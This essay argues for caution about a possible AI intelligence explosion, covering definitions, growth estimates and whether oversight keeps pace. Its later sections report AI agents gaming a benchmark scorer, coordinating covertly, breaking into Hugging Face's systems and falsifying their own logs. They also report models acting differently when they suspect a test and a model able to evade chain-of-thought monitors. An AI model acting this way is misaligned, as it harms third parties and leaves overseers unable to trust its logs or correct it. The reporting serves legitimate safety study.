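# The case for caution as AI approaches a technological singularity

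## What a technological singularity is and how the argument for caution runs

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is too fast or too deep for people to foresee or steer. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, and from physics, where the familiar example is the centre of a black hole. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word in a 1983 magazine article, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* brought it into wide use.

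For years the idea of a singularity circulated mainly on internet forums and in popular books, as the philosopher David Chalmers complained in *The Singularity* (2010). AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones, and the singularity has become a policy issue. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments to prepare for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in how powerful AI appears and how it is regulated.

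Advocates of caution argue that governments and developers should act before anyone has proved the danger. Critics reply that these advocates overstate the danger, that the losses from delay would be too great, or that the proposed measures would fail.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mixing together three separate ideas: the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change.

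The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out that condition when he quotes the sentence, but Vinge includes it.

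Chalmers set out Good's reasoning in three steps: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to superintelligence. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. His argument is therefore compatible with a human decision to stop.

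For Vinge, the singularity is a limit to foresight. Once minds greater than human ones drive events, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought the closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals, and that several routes could lead there, including computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and biological improvement of the human brain. Yudkowsky distinguishes a modest version of this idea, in which the future becomes far stranger than people expect, from a strong version, in which it is wholly unpredictable. Chess illustrates the difficulty of prediction, since a person who could predict where the computer Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

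The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as the steep part of a long exponential curve. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that technology grows exponentially and that people misjudge it because any short stretch of such a curve looks straight. For example, lily pads that keep doubling can cover under 1% of a lake and fill it seven doublings later. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In a question-and-answer text for the book, he dated the singularity to 2045.

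The argument for caution depends on Good's meaning. The main concern is that AI capability could grow faster than people can adapt oversight and law, and the feedback loop Good described is a reason to expect that gap to open quickly. The argument also relies on the modest version of Vinge's claim. The strong version would undermine it, because someone who can foresee nothing cannot call the future dangerous or expect any precaution to help. The argument does not need Kurzweil's smooth curves, and if they were accurate they would make the problem easier, since a government that knows when a threat will arrive can plan for it.

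A singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and somewhat more intelligent. Each successor, being twice as fast, does the same in half the time. The generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into 4 years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers notes, but a process that stopped at physical limits could still end far above human ability. Kurzweil also expects growth rates to stay finite. Chan and colleagues use an even more modest definition, in which AI compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less.

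A finite explosion could be slow or abrupt. In a talk for the Accelerating Change 2005 conference, Vinge contrasted a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no clear beginning, with a "hard takeoff", which might last under 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Caution could be justified in either case, but in a hard takeoff only precautions already in place would help.

### How companies build and release a frontier model

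A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To build one, a developer first assembles data and computing power ("compute"), which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Some proposals for controlling AI start with these chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

The model consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first phase of training, a program repeatedly has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can last three months or more. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they often learn what a model can do only by trying it.

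Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant or agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). People supply examples of good answers and rate the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model makes many attempts and learns from whether they succeed. Further post-training may improve an existing model without another long training run, which complicates any rule based only on the size of the run.

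Developers test a model during and after training. They measure its general ability, look for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems, and hire people to try to defeat its safeguards. Outside experts sometimes run their own tests. Several proposals would make the next step depend on the results.

AI companies usually use a new model internally before they release it, including for research on the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated in this way without outsiders seeing it. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late to address that danger.

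A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, add restrictions or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the company has no practical way to recall the copies.

### Superintelligence, alignment, loss of control and deep uncertainty

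Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. By Chalmers's standard, a superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which leaves aside whether such a machine would be conscious. Systems that excel in only one field do not meet the definition. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes general superintelligence from superintelligence in a single domain, and Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general.

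Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. If training rewards a model for passing automatic checks on its code, the model may learn to pass them without writing correct code. It is then misaligned in that respect, however skilled it is. Alignment does not guarantee good results, since a system that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with its user.

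Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. People can switch off a weak system that misbehaves, so the danger comes from systems that are both misaligned and capable enough to resist or evade correction. This worry is older than the present sense of the word "singularity". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control "at some stage".

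The last distinction is between risk and deep uncertainty. An insurer with long records of house fires faces ordinary risk and can estimate how many houses will burn next year. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. Past forecasts suggest that AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Chalmers collected several of them. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers himself, writing in 2010, would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. That probability is based on his own judgement rather than a record of past cases.

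### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI may soon speed up its own development.
2. Human understanding and control of AI are not keeping up.
3. Some failures could not be undone.
4. A grave, irreversible threat justifies action before proof.
5. Caution is worth its cost.
6. Measures exist that would reduce the danger.

Therefore governments and developers should take such measures now, before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

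The word "may" makes premise 1 easier to defend, since supporters need to show only a serious possibility. To do so, they need measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research and a reason to think that these contributions build on one another. Doubters point to frictions, of which Chan and colleagues name four: diminishing returns to research, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. More radical doubters deny that computers could match human thought at all. Chalmers counts the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose among them. The philosopher David Thorstad calls the claims of the singularity hypothesis ambitious. Without this premise, the argument would be weaker and lose much of its urgency, but it would not fail entirely, because AI that improved at a steady pace could still outrun control.

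Premise 2 compares two rates, so evidence about capability alone cannot establish it. Establishing it also requires tests of whether overseers notice what a model is doing, incident reports, and audits of companies' internal practice. People who expect AI to speed up safety research as much as everything else tend to reject the premise, as do people who trust containment. Vinge reports the engineer Eric Drexler's view that rules or physical confinement would let people use superhuman machines safely, but he disagrees. He asks the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly, and argues that the prisoner would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

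The claim that some failures could not be undone is harder to test, because nobody can observe such a failure and then try again. Its defenders have to reason about mechanisms, such as whether an AI system could copy itself beyond its operator's reach, and draw comparisons with other irreversible events, such as extinctions. People who expect a soft takeoff are the most likely to object, because a slow transition leaves time to notice and repair mistakes.

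Premise 4 is a claim about how people ought to decide, so no experiment could settle it. It belongs to ethics, law and decision theory, and its best-known form is the precautionary principle. Its usual opponents are economists and lawyers who want policy to rest on a comparison of expected costs and benefits. They fear that a rule without probabilities would let people justify any restriction with a frightening enough story.

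Supporters of premise 5 have to estimate what benefits would be lost through delay. Chan and colleagues warn about an intelligence explosion but also say it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Good's article begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Anyone who agrees with that sentence will consider delay itself a danger. In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin proposes limiting the losses from caution by choosing measures that bring immediate benefits, or do little harm, even if the singularity never comes. His examples are job retraining, funding for the arts and a broader education. These measures address mass unemployment, his particular fear, but would do nothing to keep an AI system under control.

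Premise 6 is a matter of engineering and politics: whether anyone can verify compliance, whether states would enforce the rules on themselves, and how similar controls have worked before. Kurzweil rejects relinquishing dangerous technologies because he thinks it would drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists who could build defences. Vinge thought human extinction was a possible outcome of the singularity, but still held that a law against building such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His objection applies less strongly to required safety tests than to a ban, because a country that requires tests gives up less to its rivals than one that stops development. Premises 5 and 6 could therefore both be true of the tests and false of a ban.

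## Whether AI that builds AI would advance explosively

The first premise in the argument for caution is that AI may soon speed up its own development. AI systems already help with AI research, so the disagreement is over how strong this feedback is. Weak feedback would speed up progress somewhat and then fade, while strong feedback would make each advance take less time than the one before, which is what Good meant by an intelligence explosion.

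Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems expand the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Hardware could also drive such a loop, but chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can use improved software almost at once. They therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

The AI workforce could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to 8 hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match that of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that don't yet exist,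 ones that match top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems.

### A toy model of the loop

If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The measure of this is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

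At r = 1, the total work done so far has to double for efficiency to double. At r = 0.5, it has to quadruple. In general, total work must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. Because twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the model gives these results:

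| r | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 341 years |

At r = 2, an infinite series of doublings would fit into just under 14 months, much like Chalmers's example of machines that design ever faster successors. Physical limits would stop any real series before then. At r = 1, progress is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. Below 1, successive doublings take longer even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

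### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. More recently, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared historical progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

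Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their formula differs slightly from the toy model because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If discovery only doubled, with the same r of about 1.4, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion does not depend much on that assumption.

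The answer depends more on whether the historical data measure the right thing. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software advances work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Estimates of r may therefore credit software with gains that also required more chips, which would make r too high for a world where computing power is fixed. Other flaws make the estimates too low. Most ignore improvements made after pre-training and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones.

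Knowing the correct value of r would not be enough to determine how large an explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also considers how much automation would initially speed up progress, how far software is from its efficiency limits, and how much returns diminish when many researchers work in parallel.

### How computing power, data and time could break the loop

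Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training trial models, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Millions of AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that a software explosion would be impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions.

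A related problem is that better algorithms may need more computing power before they bring any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further has no effect. They add that researchers may have developed such algorithms because chips were becoming plentiful, and might develop different ones if chips were scarce.

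Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead. AI research shares some of this advantage because agents can quickly test changes to software, but in biology feedback comes from slower and costlier laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in tasks a computer can easily check, from a broad one that transforms the economy, and they think the narrow kind is more likely in the near term.

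Some parts of AI research may be impossible to automate. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that one's use to zero would at most double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up only until the other process became the constraint.

Long training runs set another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time each trip around the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. The endless series at r = 2 is therefore unrealistic while each generation needs months of training. But Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if each generation takes three months and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, AI would be 1,024 times better after one year. A fixed delay therefore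 rules out the mathematical singularity but still permits an acceleration that few institutions could keep up with. Post-training might also shorten the delay.

The toy model leaves out money, which strengthens the feedback. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pay for more chips. Politics may weaken this second loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

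### Measured trends in capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon at first doubled about every 7 months and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would complete tasks that take experts several months. The UK AI Security Institute, in a May 2026 post on cyber capability, gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a version of the measure that requires 80% success. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, which makes the trend hard to check for the newest models.

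The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward curve in such results the clearest signal of an acceleration. Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024, but the line has been fairly straight since. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measured for the period since 2024.

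Neither trend proves that the loop is at work. The change in 2024 came too early for AI systems doing research to explain it, since AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Growing investment in computing power is a more likely cause. If AI systems were now contributing a great deal to AI research, the index should have begun to bend upwards again in 2026, and so far it has not.

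### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. The companies also define terms differently. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill point out that some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth without human help. A company whose programmers use AI tools already meets the looser definition.

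Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces a change from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also report its figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic describes this work as "led" by Claude, its family of AI models, and says it used its own models to make the ratings.

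These figures are shares of the work and don't measure how much faster it goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one stage of a process makes the next slowest stage the limit. Anthropic's comparison of its models' research judgement with that of human researchers is more telling. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

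According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI's systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Such spending shows that OpenAI expects the agents to be useful, but it does not measure what they discovered. GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

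### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r in the toy model. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research each roughly tripled every year. For the third number they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch index when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7. For AI to advance explosively, the middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research over about 15% more productive.

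The best available estimate is that each additional point raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

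Their margin is narrower than it looks. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8%. The gain per point is also probably rising, since the improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation is therefore good evidence against a self-sustaining loop over the past two years, but weak evidence about the next two.

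Anthropic's estimate is more reassuring. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, said that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, putting the requirement at around a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work, while Anthropic's estimate implies about fortyfold. The disagreement is about the extent to which faster thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, and only experiments inside the companies could settle it.

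METR has tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human experts had already worked on the problem, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% by human effort. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If that comparison holds, automation brings some quick gains, and then progress returns to its old pace.

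Todd likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Cunningham and Whitfill, however, found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and wrote in their note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He says that sustained, accelerating growth in general intelligence would be extraordinary, so those who predict it need unusually good evidence. This demand is fair. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, and the estimates of r do not justify that certainty. The argument for caution needs less evidence because its premise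 is only that an explosion may happen.

Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Defenders reply that better AI, unlike better chips, would add to its own research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues agree that past software progress would not have accelerated with a fixed number of human researchers. An explosion would have to come from AI doing the research, and the estimates of r are attempts to measure whether that would be enough.

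He also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches those limits, so the dispute is about how much room for improvement remains. There was a lot of room recently. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Some components have much less room, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in efficiency.

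Thorstad's last point is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. The Epoch index also rises by roughly equal steps each time computing power multiplies. But equal steps can still produce an acceleration if each one raises research productivity by a large enough percentage. Companies could test Thorstad's objection by measuring whether this 15% condition holds. His criticism succeeds against confident predictions of a singularity, but it does not show that the loop will stay weak.

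### Forecasts and what a moderate loop would mean

Experts disagree widely, partly because surveys ask them about different events. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, which cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey where 53% of AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least about as likely as not. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark has a commercial interest in that prospect. His forecast about autonomy also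 doesn't imply an explosion, because an AI could build its successor unaided even if progress were slowing.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. More data may not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same figures differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also shows mathematically that a self-improvement loop that has only just become self-sustaining can look like ordinary acceleration at first. A government that waited for unmistakable signs in the data might therefore recognise the change late.

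A loop that fades too soon to be called a singularity could still cause trouble, because it could run its course before most legislatures could pass a law. Suppose that automation initially makes research ten times as fast but r is only 0.5. Four doublings of AI software efficiency that would each have taken 4 months would instead take 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 months. The software would become 16 times as efficient in 6 months instead of 16, and the next doubling would take 6.4 months, longer than before automation.

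If the loop is only moderately strong, advocates of caution can no longer claim that events would soon escape all human influence. People would have some time to observe failures and correct their rules. The case for caution would then depend more on whether oversight can keep up with a faster but finite pace, and on preparations made before the pace changes. The easiest preparation is to collect better data. Outsiders still lack basic figures on how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, and both Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to provide them.

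## Whether understanding and control are falling behind

The second premise is that human understanding and control of AI are not keeping up with its abilities. Four kinds of work could fall behind: measuring what a model can do, explaining its behaviour, aligning it with what people intend, and containing it when alignment fails. Each can partly make up for weakness in another. A developer that cannot explain a model's behaviour may still be able to run it safely behind strong barriers, and weak barriers matter less if a model does not tend to try to get past them. The best-documented failure so far, at OpenAI in July 2026, involved all four.

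### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

Two detailed accounts followed in August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

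OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must produce a working attack that exploits it. A successful attack reveals a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and intended each to work alone and without the internet. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

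Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one agent found that it could leave messages for the others in a shared software repository. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They took names, set up mailboxes, divided up the work and adopted rules for vetoing one another's plans. One long-running agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

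The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some searched for clues on Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests. On 11 July, hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face itself. About 700 took part, including over 90% of those using the message board at the height of the attack.

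Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored stolen material in a stranger's account on another online service and took over a customer's application on a third service. Separately, agents attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and gained administrator access.

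The harm was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that five datasets, all apparently connected with this kind of test, were the only customer content the agents accessed. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

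### Measuring what models can do

Measurement would be keeping up if tests could still distinguish the strongest models from slightly weaker ones, and if the results predicted how models behave outside the test. METR's time-horizon tasks no longer meet the first condition, because their results for the newest models are unreliable. The Epoch index, which measures general ability, still separates the newest models from their predecessors.

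ExploitGym is a hard test, but its scores can still mislead. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of its 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Scores that count these tasks as failures are too low. The scorer could also give too much credit, since Wijk and colleagues understand that it never checked how agents had obtained their flags. An agent could therefore have earned full marks by submitting a flag it had worked out without attacking anything, with no need for the elaborate plans agents made to deceive the scorer.

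Test results also become harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two OpenAI models to reason from written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding relevant information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers raised and lowered this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when it was higher. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

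The ExploitGym agents reacted differently. They knew they were being tested because they had read the paper about the test, and they attacked a real company to get a better score. Knowing about a test can therefore lead a model to hide bad behaviour or to behave badly, depending on what it thinks the examiners reward. Harder tasks would make it possible to rank models again, but they would not solve this problem.

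### Explaining why models act as they do

Investigators would be keeping up if they could find and confirm the cause of a model's behaviour before its developer moved on to a more capable model. Their main tool at present is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can tell what a model is doing from this reasoning and from its actions.

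After the July incident, chains of thought were very informative. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of earlier runs to find out how the behaviour had developed. The difficulty was the amount of material. Wijk and colleagues had 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

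The model made errors that Wijk and colleagues did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It had also taken part in the attack under investigation. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They could not run the main research model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

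The two accounts disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, though an AI made this classification and nobody checked it closely. If the agents were mainly looking for something other than solutions, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent such an attack.

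The accounts also differ on whether the logs are intact. Agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This disagreement needs to be resolved because the investigators relied largely on such logs to understand the incident.

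Chains of thought may also become less informative. In a mid-2025 paper, researchers including several from OpenAI called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its own tests showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The tests measure whether the written reasoning contains the evidence a monitor would need to catch misbehaviour.

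OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, Astra would still have to write down enough for a monitor to notice when working on a long and difficult task, such as planning an attack. This limits the danger, but the limit depends on how much thinking a model can do without writing.

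Future designs may remove the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which a model passes its work through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts Fortune consulted did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's results, but they feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

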